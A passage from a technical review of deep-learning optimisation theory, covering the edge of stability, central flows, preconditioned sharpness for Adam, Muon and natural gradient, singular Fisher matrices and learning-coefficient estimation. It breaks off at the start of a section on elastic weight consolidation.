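In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to classify 5,000 small images. At a very low learning rate, its sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they named progressive sharpening. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the quadratic model predicts. The swings were at first too small to affect the loss. After about 215 steps the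 loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling over long periods, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. They called this regime the edge of stability.

Changing the learning rate during training showed that the threshold was limiting the sharpness. Training ran at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, and the learning rate was then cut to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

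In VGG, a standard image network, training with near-infinitesimal steps raised the sharpness from 6.3 to 2,228. Gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 to stay below the threshold throughout such a run. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wide networks, which is consistent with the convergence proofs for very wide networks, where the Jacobian hardly changes. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually fell at the end of training because the second derivative of the loss shrinks as predictions become confident, as p(1 − p) does in the one-logit model.

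Some of this behaviour follows from algebra, as Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, point out. Let g be the gradient and D the average curvature of the loss along one step, weighted so that the second-order formula gives the exact change. Then

$$\Delta L = -\eta\left(1-\tfrac{\eta}{2}D\right)\|g\|^2$$

The loss falls exactly when D, the curvature in the direction of the step, is below 2/η. So if the loss falls steadily and later starts to oscillate, D must have risen to 2/η. The identity does not explain why the sharpness should also settle at 2/η, because sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction and can be much higher than D.

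### How oscillations reduce sharpness

The earlier two-weight network, with output uv, shows why training does not diverge. With squared error and a target of 1, every pair with uv = 1 is a minimum, and the sharpness there is u² + v². With a learning rate of 0.25, the threshold is 8. The sharpness at u = 3, v = ⅓ is 9.1, so gradient descent should not be able to settle near that minimum. The table shows a run that starts at u = 3, v = 0.35. Its last column gives the sharpness of the minimum that infinitesimal steps would reach from the current point.

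| Step | uv − 1, predicted by a fixed quadratic | uv − 1, true loss | Sharpness of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.1 |
| 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 8.8 |
| 15 | −1.98 | −0.86 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 0.22 | 6.7 |

The quadratic approximation is accurate for the first few swings. The loss rises about 300-fold by step 15, then falls towards zero because the swings have moved the weights to a flatter minimum. Each step multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²(uv − 1)². Infinitesimal steps would leave u² − v² unchanged. With finite steps, it barely changes when the error uv − 1 is small but shrinks quickly when the error is large, and the sharpness shrinks with it.

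In a general network, the same effect comes from the third-order term of the loss. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose the parameters are a distance x from a reference point θ̄ along the sharpest eigenvector q, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is

$$\nabla L(\bar\theta + xq) = \nabla L(\bar\theta) + x\,S(\bar\theta)\,q + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta) + O(x^3)$$

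A quadratic model stops at the middle term, which produces the oscillation. The last term is a multiple of the gradient of the sharpness. Because gradient descent subtracts this term, every step also reduces the sharpness, with an effective step size of ½ηx². Since x² is positive on both sides of the valley, these reductions add up over successive swings, while the contributions of the middle term cancel.

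Progressive sharpening pushes S above 2/η, which makes the oscillation grow. The larger oscillation pushes S back below 2/η, and the oscillation then dies down until S rises again. This cycle is called self-stabilisation. In the two-weight network it runs only once, because nothing pushes S back up.

### Predicting the averaged path

The individual swings are hard to predict, and they often become chaotic once several eigenvalues reach the threshold together. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore predicted the average path instead. Averaging the expansion over many swings removes the term in x and leaves the term in x², so the averaged parameters θ follow

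$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\theta)\right]$$

where σ² is the average of x². The variance σ² looks like an unknown, but only one value keeps the sharpness constant. The rate at which S changes along this path is the product of ∇S with dθ/dt. Setting it to zero gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S,\, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

Substituting this back removes any part of the loss gradient that would raise the sharpness. The resulting path, called the central flow, follows the boundary S = 2/η and lowers the loss as fast as that constraint allows. The loss along this path falls steadily, even when the measured loss goes up and down.

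They tested the flow against real training runs. In an image-classifying transformer trained at η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. After that, the parameters moved further and further from the path of infinitesimal gradient steps but stayed close to the central flow. The formula for σ² also matched the measured size of the oscillations. Similar flows predicted the averaged loss curves of RMSProp, a simplified relative of Adam.

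The derivation assumes, based on experiments, that S stays at 2/η. Litman (2026) objects in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* that such accounts explain how training regulates itself near the threshold but not why it gets there from an arbitrary starting point. Litman derives a formula for the change in loss that, when summed over many steps, forces the curvature towards 2/η.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, identifies conditions under which the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. The loss must form a steep valley whose floor has a slope proportional to a small number ε. The swings then take a few steps, the self-stabilisation cycle takes about 1/√ε steps (100 if ε = 0.0001), and movement along the valley takes about 1/ε steps (10,000). This separation justifies averaging over the swings and cycles. Berthier's calculation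 is formal and does not prove convergence. It also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η. He notes that artificial examples can violate this assumption, in which case the central flow fails.

These results describe one way the fixed-matrix assumption fails. A Hessian measured at the start of a cycle correctly predicts that the oscillations will grow, but it can't predict that they will stop, because that happens only when the Hessian changes.

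### The threshold for preconditioned methods

A preconditioned method multiplies the gradient by P⁻¹ before taking the step. On a quadratic loss, the error vector e then changes by

$$e_{k+1} = (I - \eta P^{-1}H)\, e_k$$

The matrix P⁻¹H has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). The earlier argument applies to each eigenvalue, so the method diverges if the largest, called the preconditioned sharpness, exceeds 2/η.

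Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, tested this on Adam, whose preconditioner is a diagonal matrix that keeps changing. With Adam's form of momentum at its usual setting of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η. They first trained a new network with the preconditioner frozen at a value taken from the middle of a run. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there, as it did with ordinary Adam. Across eight adaptive methods, including AdamW, RMSProp and AdaGrad, it settled at or just above each method's threshold.

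With Adam, unlike gradient descent, the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off, because the preconditioner grew to compensate. The threshold that keeps gradient descent out of sharp regions therefore doesn't do the same for an adaptive method.

For natural gradient descent, the preconditioner P is F, so the preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of F^(−1/2)HF^(−1/2). If H equals F, this matrix is the identity, and the limit on the learning rate is 2 however sharp the loss is. A learning rate between 1 and 2 overshoots but still converges, and one above 2 diverges. This limit is derived from the quadratic model. Published measurements of preconditioned sharpness cover Adam and its relatives, AdaGrad and Muon, but apparently not natural gradient descent or K-FAC, so nobody has shown that either trains at its edge of stability.

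The derivation also depends on conditions that real training can break:

- **The quadratic must be accurate over the whole step.** H equals F everywhere in the one-logit model, yet the unit step from p = 0.01 overshot by 45 logits at half the permitted learning rate. The limit of 2 applies close to the target of p = 0.50.
- **F must be up to date.** If the one-logit model reaches p = 0.50 still using the value of F from p = 0.01, the preconditioned sharpness is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25, and the limit falls from 2 to 0.08.
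- **H must be close to F.** In the two-weight network at u = v = 0.1, raising one weight and lowering the other has a curvature of 0.99 in H and zero in F. With damping of 0.1, the preconditioned sharpness in that direction is 9.9, so the limit is 0.20 if the matrix stays fixed. Recomputing F after every step changes the limit only slightly, to 0.24.

If F tracked H closely, the preconditioned sharpness would stay near 1 however sharp the loss became. Natural gradient descent would then not avoid sharp regions, just as Adam can enter them because its preconditioner grows. This is an inference from the formula, and it would be easy to test on a small network.

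### Optimisers that exceed the threshold

The largest reported violations of the threshold are in *The Road Taken* (Lee and Lee, 2026). Lee and Lee trained a small image classifier with 13 full-batch optimisers at five learning rates each, and divided the preconditioned sharpness by its momentum-adjusted threshold. The ratio ranged from 0.79 to 21.1. For plain gradient descent, it rose with the learning rate from 0.90 to 1.62. For AdaGrad, it was 1.42 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 21.1 at 0.1. This strong dependence on the learning rate may be why AdaGrad was close to its threshold in the 2022 experiments.

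A ratio of 21.1 is a severe failure of the fixed quadratic. If the Hessian and the preconditioner both stayed as they were, any error along the sharpest direction would grow 41-fold with every step. Lee and Lee attribute the high ratios mainly to the direction of the updates, which often lie far from the sharpest direction. They propose a measure based on the update that the optimiser actually makes:

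$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{\text{actual fall in loss}}{\text{fall predicted from the gradient alone}}$$

A value of 0 means that curvature removed none of the predicted improvement, 1 means that it removed all of it, and anything above 1 means that the loss rose. The table compares typical values of the two measures, except for AdaGrad, where it gives the most extreme case.

| Optimiser | Sharpness ÷ threshold | ζ |
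|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Adam | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AdamW | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gradient descent | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| AdaGrad, learning rate 0.1 | 21.07 | 1.00 |

The new measure is much more consistent, but this follows partly from its definition. Whenever the loss changes little in a step compared with what the gradient predicts, ζ has to be close to 1, whatever the reason. It also describes a step that has already happened, so it can't be used to tell beforehand which learning rate is safe. However, it is faster to compute than the sharpness, taking 5 milliseconds per step instead of 110 in the paper's test, because it needs no products with the Hessian.

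Computing ζ would take very little extra computation in natural gradient descent with the Levenberg–Marquardt rule, which already measures the actual fall in loss. If the loss is exactly quadratic and H equals F, ζ is η/2, so a unit step should give 0.5. A value well away from 0.5 would show that the curvature along the step differed from F's estimate, but not whether F was wrong at the start or the curvature changed during the step.

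Lee and Lee also replaced the average curvature over each step with the curvature at its starting point, and the results changed little. So in their runs, the second-order model described single steps well even where repeated steps on the same quadratic would have diverged. The evidence comes from one small network trained without random batches.

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) derived Muon's implicit preconditioner and measured the preconditioned sharpness at two learning rates on a small image classifier. Muon also trained above its threshold in both runs without diverging. They suggest that its updates are poorly aligned with the sharpest directions, but did not test this. Muon is one of the measured methods closest in form to K-FAC, since neither uses a diagonal preconditioner. But Muon's preconditioner depends on the latest running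 average of the gradient and can change quickly, while K-FAC averages its matrices over many batches. Treating the preconditioner as fixed for a few steps is therefore more reasonable for K-FAC.

A poor choice of sharpness measure may also explain Muon's behaviour. Muon's update is closely related to steepest descent with step length defined as the largest singular value of the weight change. Islamov and colleagues measured sharpness using that definition for a simpler method of this kind, and found that it hovered near 2/η or slightly above.

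For such methods, crossing the threshold may not cause divergence. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (Zaika and Shumaylov, 2026) proved that, on quadratic losses, crossing it guarantees divergence from almost every starting point only if the length of a step d has the form √(dᵀPd) for some fixed positive-definite matrix P, such as a fixed, invertible F. Under other smooth definitions of length, some runs converge beyond the first threshold. In one two-dimensional example, the first threshold is at a learning rate of 4/3, but runs from about a third of starting directions still converge at learning rates up to 2. The theorem doesn't cover Muon directly, because the largest singular value is not a smooth function of the weights.

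### Language-model pretraining

Language models train on random batches, and small batches tend to keep the sharpness lower, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues noted in 2021. In the image-classification runs of *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* (2024), the sharpness stayed below 2/η at every learning rate except the largest.

Random batches can also lower the threshold. Suppose the curvature in some direction is 0 for half the batches and 2 for the other half. The average curvature is 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable in that direction for learning rates η below 2. With random batches, each batch of curvature 2 multiplies the error by 1 − 2η, and the average squared error grows once η exceeds 1. Comparing the average sharpness with 2/η is therefore not a reliable test of stability when batches are random.

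Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested stability by simulation. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, on models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Most runs used the optimiser AdamW. Each local simulation started from a checkpoint and worked as follows:

1. Replace the loss on every batch with its second-order Taylor expansion at the checkpoint.
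2. Freeze the preconditioner, but let the momentum evolve as usual.
3. Train on these quadratic losses with a sequence of batches, and record how far the parameters move from the checkpoint.

The simulation therefore combines the quadratic model of the loss with the fixed-matrix assumption. It failed in two ways, while the real training runs remained stable.

#### Negative curvature

Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue λ, each step of gradient descent on a quadratic multiplies the distance from the stationary point by 1 + η|λ|, which is greater than 1 at every learning rate η. A lower learning rate slows this growth but doesn't prevent it. Cai and colleagues found negative eigenvalues throughout pretraining, but after the warm-up period they were less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. They call this combination the edge of convexity.

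Even small negative eigenvalues matter over many steps. If plain gradient descent is at the 2/η threshold and the negative eigenvalue is a hundredth the size of the largest positive one, the distance from the quadratic's stationary point along the negative eigenvector grows by 2% per step, or about a thousandfold in 350 steps. The real loss cannot keep curving downwards over such a distance.

These eigenvalues are small, whereas Meterez and colleagues measured large negative ones. The measurement method could explain part of the difference, because Cai and colleagues showed that a Hessian computed on a single batch exaggerates negative curvature. When they computed it separately on ten batches, the sharpest upward-curving direction was nearly the same each time, but the most negative directions were almost unrelated. They therefore drew a new batch at every step of their estimate to average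 out curvature peculiar to any one batch.

#### Positive curvature

To isolate the effect of the learning rate, Cai and colleagues added just enough upward curvature in every direction to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. They ran the simulation at several learning rates around the real one. In a typical case, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. At most checkpoints across the range of model sizes, the critical learning rate was close to the one in use, which is how they define the edge of stability for training with random batches.

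This failure was common but not universal. It depended on two settings:

- **Batch size.** With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, the smallest model was at the edge for much of its training. With 256, the simulations after the early phase stayed bounded at every learning rate tested. The batch size at which the edge appeared varied between five datasets, and tended to be larger where training could use larger batches without a worse final loss.
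- **Learning rate.** Training often left the edge when the learning rate fell. After a moderate cut, curvature could grow until training returned to the edge. After a large enough cut, it stayed away for the rest of the run.

The batch-size comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because Cai and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and one of AdamW's averaging settings for each batch size. Very high learning rates took training far beyond the edge of stability. With a peak of 0.04, the critical learning rate averaged only a tenth of the rate in use. Those runs did not diverge, but they ended with a higher loss.

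These are the largest models with such measurements, but they are still small compared with current commercial models, and the experiments do not include natural gradient descent. The results fit Meterez and colleagues' observation that the quadratic approximations improved late in training, as the learning rate fell.

#### What the Fisher matrix can detect

A local simulation that used F instead of H could not show the negative-curvature failure. F has no negative eigenvalues, so its quadratic cannot predict runaway growth that occurs at every learning rate, even where the loss curves downwards, as it does in the two-weight network at u = v = 0.1.

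Preconditioning with F does not remove negative curvature. The preconditioned Hessian F^(−1/2)HF^(−1/2) has as many negative eigenvalues as H, because multiplying on both sides by the same invertible symmetric matrix preserves their number. On the true second-order expansion of the loss, natural gradient descent would therefore diverge along directions of negative curvature, as gradient descent does. This divergence disappears only when F replaces H in the quadratic model, which also discards the information about negative curvature. Checking whether training is near a saddle point therefore requires Hessian-vector products.

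## Directions in which the Fisher matrix is zero

F has no negative eigenvalues, but it can have zero ones. If d is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then under the quadratic approximation ½dᵀFd, a step of any length along d leaves the model's predictions unchanged. This is exactly right for some directions, but along others the predictions do change, though only through terms of higher order than the quadratic.

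### Free directions and higher-order directions

A model with two weights shows both cases. It predicts a normal distribution with mean abx and variance 1, so it is the two-weight network from earlier sections with an input x. The derivatives of the mean with respect to a and b are bx and ax, which gives

$$F = \mathbb{E}[x^2]\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of F are 0 and E[x²](a² + b²), so F has rank at most one. At a = b = 0, every entry of F is zero.

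Away from that point, the zero eigenvalue comes from a rescaling symmetry. Doubling a and halving b leaves ab unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. ReLU networks have the same symmetry, since we can double the weights and bias going into a hidden unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the network's output.

Settings with the same product ab lie on a curve, and the eigenvector (a, −b) is tangent to it. A straight step in that direction gradually leaves the curve. With E[x²] = 1, here and below, raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 from a = b = 1 gives a product of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.00005 nats. Moving instead to a = 1.1 and b = 1/1.1 keeps the product at 1, so the divergence is zero.

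At a = b = 0, the formula predicts no divergence in any direction. If we change only a, that is correct however far we go, because the product stays at zero. If we raise both weights by t, the mean becomes t²x and the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\, t^4\, \mathbb{E}[x^2]$$

This is 0.00005 nats for t = 0.1, 0.5 for t = 1 and 8 for t = 2. F at the origin does not distinguish this direction from those that leave the distribution unchanged.

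Directions in which F is zero at a point can be distinguished by the values of F nearby, which reflect how fast the divergence grows along each direction. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, proves that if the divergence grows as t²ᵏ along a path leaving the point in such a direction, then dᵀFd, where d is the unit vector along the path, shrinks as t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ as t approaches zero. At a = b = t, the unit vector along the diagonal gives dᵀFd = 2t², so k = 2, which matches the fourth-order growth of the divergence.

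### Steps without an inverse

The natural gradient step solves Fd = −g, where g is the gradient. Suppose the target product is 1. The two rows of the equation then reduce to a single condition on the changes in a and b:

$$b\,d_a + a\,d_b = 1 - ab$$

One equation cannot fix two unknowns. Adding any multiple of (a, −b) to a solution gives another solution, so F has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse picks the shortest one:

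$$d = \frac{1-ab}{a^2+b^2}\begin{pmatrix} b \\ a \end{pmatrix}$$

In general, the pseudo-inverse inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero. Karakida and Osawa obtain the same step by taking a damped step and letting the damping go to zero. With damping λ, the denominator here becomes a² + b² + λ. The table gives the product ab after one step towards the target of 1.

| Starting value of a and b | Pseudo-inverse | Damped, λ = 0.1 |
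|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 0.00012 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pseudo-inverse step grows without limit as the starting point approaches the origin, but at the origin it is zero because the gradient is zero there too. Damping keeps the step bounded, but close to the origin it reduces the method to gradient descent with a learning rate of about 10, so each step multiplies both weights by about 11. Neither method can leave the origin if it starts there, but the origin is a saddle point, so a small random perturbation is enough to escape.

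The pseudo-inverse also makes the method less independent of coordinates, because it chooses the shortest step by straight-line length in the parameters. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) describe the same model because their products are equal, but if the target product is 2, one pseudo-inverse step gives 2.25 from the first and 2.0001 from the second.

### Singular regions and plateaus

In *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) analyse a similar model, with output vφ(w·x) plus noise, where φ is the tanh function. If either v or w is zero, the output before noise is zero whatever the value of the other. F has no inverse anywhere on this set of parameters, so the Cramér–Rao bound fails there. Maximum-likelihood estimates also no longer approach a normal distribution as the data accumulate. The efficiency theorem for the natural gradient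 therefore does not apply when the true parameters lie in this set.

Training can also slow to a plateau near such a set. In the abx model, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes about 60 steps from a = b = 0.001 to raise the product ab to 0.1. Over those steps, the loss (half the squared error in the product) falls only from 0.50 to 0.41.

*Dynamics of Learning in MLP* (Amari, Ozeki and colleagues, 2018) gives a richer example, a network with two hidden units and one linear output. If the two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. When training comes near this region, the pair quickly reaches the best approximation of the target that a single unit could provide, while the difference between the units hardly changes. The line where the units are identical has one stretch that attracts nearby training paths and another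 that repels them. A typical path reaches the attracting stretch, wanders along it for a long time and finally leaves through the repelling one.

Amari and colleagues report that natural gradient learning is free of this slowdown. In the abx model, the slowdown occurs because gradient descent with infinitesimal steps changes the product ab at a rate of (a² + b²)(1 − ab), which is tiny near the origin. The natural gradient cancels the factor a² + b², so the error halves in the same time from any starting point where F is non-zero.

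However, the weights have to move very fast to do this. At a = b = 0.001, their speed is about 707 per unit of time, and a finite step at that speed produces the 250,000 in the table. The equations that Amari and colleagues use for learning near the singular region treat time as continuous, which removes the problem. *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* lists three difficulties with the natural gradient in multilayer networks: instability near singular points, the need to know the input distribution, and the time it takes to invert the matrix.

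*Towards Modeling and Resolving Singular Parameter Spaces using Stratifolds* (2021) raises a different objection, about paths that have to pass through a singular point. Even with infinitesimal steps, the natural gradient path that starts from a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 with a target of 1 runs straight into the origin. It arrives after 0.22 units of time at infinite speed, and the equation doesn't determine where it goes next. If the path starts from b = −0.4 instead, it misses the origin and crosses b = 0 at a = 0.3. Paths should therefore rarely hit the origin exactly, but those that pass close to it still require very small steps.

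It is less clear how much this matters in large networks. Amari and colleagues found that joining small singular networks into a larger one removes the attracting stretch if the best solution lies outside the singular region. Many saddle points with eigenvalues close to zero remain and still slow gradient descent. The results do not cover ReLU networks.

Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari had earlier treated the case where the true network lies inside the singular region, in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*. According to *Slow dynamics due to singularities of hierarchical learning machines*, plateaus become extremely serious when the optimum is close to a singular region but not in it. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) likewise considers slow training near these regions more relevant in practice than getting stuck on them. *A Geometric Modeling of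 Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (2019) still described the dynamics of general architectures as an open question.

A form of natural gradient that needs less computation avoids some of the directions in which F is zero. Amari and Karakida (2018) prove in *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks* that the entries of F linking different units are small in wide networks with random weights, which supports inverting a separate block of F for each unit. When two units are identical, the full F is singular, but each unit's own block can still be invertible. Amari and colleagues found that this unit-by-unit version works well in singular regions.

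### Zero eigenvalues and very small ones

Some zero eigenvalues exist only because the dataset is small. Karakida and Osawa note that F is singular whenever the number of parameters exceeds the number of examples times the number of outputs. With softmax, each example contributes a matrix whose rank is at most one less than the number of classes. A network with a million parameters and 10,000 training images in ten classes must therefore have at least 910,000 zero eigenvalues. More images would remove many of these zeros, but not those caused by a symmetry. For a language model trained on a billion tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, the upper limit on the rank of F is far above the number of parameters, so this argument does not show that F has any zero eigenvalues.

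Eigenvalues can be very small without such a cause. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* calculates that in wide random networks most eigenvalues are close to zero while the largest is huge. Shirodkar distinguishes singular directions from "sloppy" ones, where F is small but never zero. He cites earlier analyses of statistical models whose eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude.

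Zero eigenvalues are hard to distinguish numerically from very small ones. Rounding errors usually turn an exact zero into a tiny nonzero number, so software that computes a pseudo-inverse needs a cutoff below which it treats eigenvalues as zero. If an eigenvalue of 10⁻¹² is just above the cutoff, the pseudo-inverse multiplies the gradient's component along that eigenvector by 10¹², whereas if it is just below, the pseudo-inverse removes that component.

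Models with the same small eigenvalue can also respond quite differently to a long step. At a = b = 0.01, the non-zero eigenvalue of F in the abx model is 0.0002. If both weights increase by 1, the predicted divergence is 0.0002 nats, but the actual divergence is 0.52 nats. In a linear model with the same F, the prediction would be exact.

### Volume near a solution

Another way to describe a solution is by how much of the surrounding parameter space performs almost as well. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to do this for models whose F has no inverse. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

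$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\,c}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent c is the learning coefficient, usually written λ. The whole number m is its multiplicity, and C is a constant.

In a regular model, where F is invertible, the region is an ellipsoid whose radii are all proportional to √ε. The learning coefficient is therefore half the number of parameters, or 1 for two parameters. The usual volume formula divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, so it fails when that determinant is zero (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*).

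Now suppose the true product in the abx model is 0. The excess loss is ½a²b², and the region within ε of the minimum is |ab| ≤ r, where r = √(2ε). It is a cross-shaped region around the two axes. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is

$$V(\varepsilon) = 4r\left(1 + \ln\tfrac1r\right)$$

The main factor is r, which is proportional to √ε, so the learning coefficient is ½. The logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. At a tolerance of 0.0001 nats, the area is 0.30, compared with 0.00063 for a regular model with excess loss ½(a² + b²). Dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the regular model's area by 100 but the cross's area by only 7.

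The rank of F could not have supplied this number. F is zero at the solution in each of these three models, yet their learning coefficients differ:

| Mean of the prediction | True value of the free quantity | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0, whatever θ is | any θ | 0 |
| θ²x | θ = 0 | ¼ |
| abx | a = b = 0 | ½ |

Shirodkar's rule gives the ¼. If the set of solutions is smooth, a single direction with divergence of order t²ᵏ contributes 1/(2k), which is ¼ when k = 2. The diagonal direction in the abx model also has k = 2, but the rule does not apply at the origin because two lines of solutions cross there.

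The coefficient c replaces the parameter count in statistical formulas. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) notes that the leading term of the generalisation error in Bayesian learning is c/n after n examples. It also proves that a code built from the model can describe n examples with about c ln n more nats than a code based on the true distribution.

### Estimating the coefficient during language-model training

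Exact values are out of reach for most networks, so researchers estimate a local version of the coefficient around the trained parameters w\*. They sample nearby settings w with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

where L is the loss, nβ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and γ is the strength of a tether to w\*. The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise to each. The estimate is

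$$\hat c = n\beta\left(\text{average sampled loss} - L(w^*)\right)$$

If the term that keeps the parameters near the reference point is weak, a direction adds ½ to this estimate when the loss grows quadratically along it, whatever the curvature, ¼ when the loss grows as the fourth power, and nothing when the loss is constant.

Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The estimates rose smoothly during training in all but the smallest models. As a check, they rounded each checkpoint's weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with larger estimates needed more values. Over much of training the relationship was nearly linear (R² of at least 0.98), though the fits left out some checkpoints. When they compressed the weight matrices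 by factorisation instead, the relationship was looser, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model it flattened late in training.

An R² that high is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate and the number of values needed both rise with training time. Plotting the number of values needed against training steps gives similar curves, and any other quantity that rises steadily during training might fit nearly as well. The theory also predicts a much smaller effect. In its formula, the coefficient c adds c/d × log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter, where d is now the number of parameters and ε is the tolerance. With a coefficient of 500, a billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.5, the coefficient adds 0.0000005 bits per parameter.

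The estimates were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic for models of this size. The tether is one likely reason. With their settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction with curvature h contributes ½ × h/(h + 10) instead of ½, assuming a locally quadratic loss and perfect sampling. Damping of 10 would shrink a natural gradient step by the same factor. A direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.045, so the estimate leaves out most of the effect of small nonzero eigenvalues.

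β is also hard to choose. In theory it should be 1/ln n, but Urdshals and colleagues found this too small for stable estimates. They cite a proof in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) that the temperature, 1/β, acts as a resolution setting for the loss landscape. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings rather than relying on the estimates' absolute values.

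The sampler is also not guaranteed to draw from the intended distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that standard convergence proofs for SGLD limit how fast the gradient can grow, and that networks with several layers exceed this limit. For example, the loss of the abx model is a fourth-degree polynomial, so its gradient grows as the cube of the weights. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the estimator is expected to have a bias that depends on the step size, and the magnitude of this bias is an open problem.

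Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them. The abx model is the smallest example of this class, whose exact coefficients are known. On networks with up to 100 million parameters, every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. A version that rescales each parameter's step, as the optimiser RMSProp does, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. The Pythia study used a sampler of this kind. On attention heads in a four-layer language model, where no exact answer exists, the rescaled version gave consistent curves over training, while plain SGLD did not. Plain SGLD could also return plausible but wrong values without any sign of error.

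Checkpoints from the middle of training are a further problem because they are not minima. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) trained five small networks on MNIST digits and varied the reference loss that the estimator subtracts. The table gives averages over the five networks. Its last row shows a variance-based estimate, which needs no reference loss.

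| Reference loss | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the checkpoint (the usual choice) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest loss among the samples | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest loss sampled around the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| None (variance-based) | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

A true learning coefficient cannot be negative. The usual estimate rises throughout training, while the next two fall, so the direction of the trend depends on the reference. Cai also tested the estimators on the loss u²v², which has the same coefficient of ½ as the abx model. At the settings used, even perfect sampling would give about 0.43 instead of ½, because the logarithm in the volume formula makes convergence very slow.

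The negative values arise because the sampler can move downhill from a checkpoint that is not a minimum. For a purely linear loss with gradient g, Cai shows that the usual estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With the Pythia settings this is −3‖g‖², so the gradient's length would have to be around 10 for this term to matter beside estimates in the hundreds. The gradient alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in the Pythia estimates, unless it was unusually large or the short sampling runs of 100 or 200 steps were far from equilibrium.

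## Predicting behaviour change in fine-tuning from the Fisher matrix

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it one task, but it can also change unrelated behaviour. For example, a language model fine-tuned on school mathematics may become more likely to answer harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, we can compute the Fisher matrix F on examples of the behaviour we want to keep. The quantity ½dᵀFd then estimates how much a weight change d will disturb that behaviour. By this estimate, the model could learn the new task along directions with eigenvalues close to zero and barely disturb the behaviour we want to keep.

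### Elastic weight consolidation

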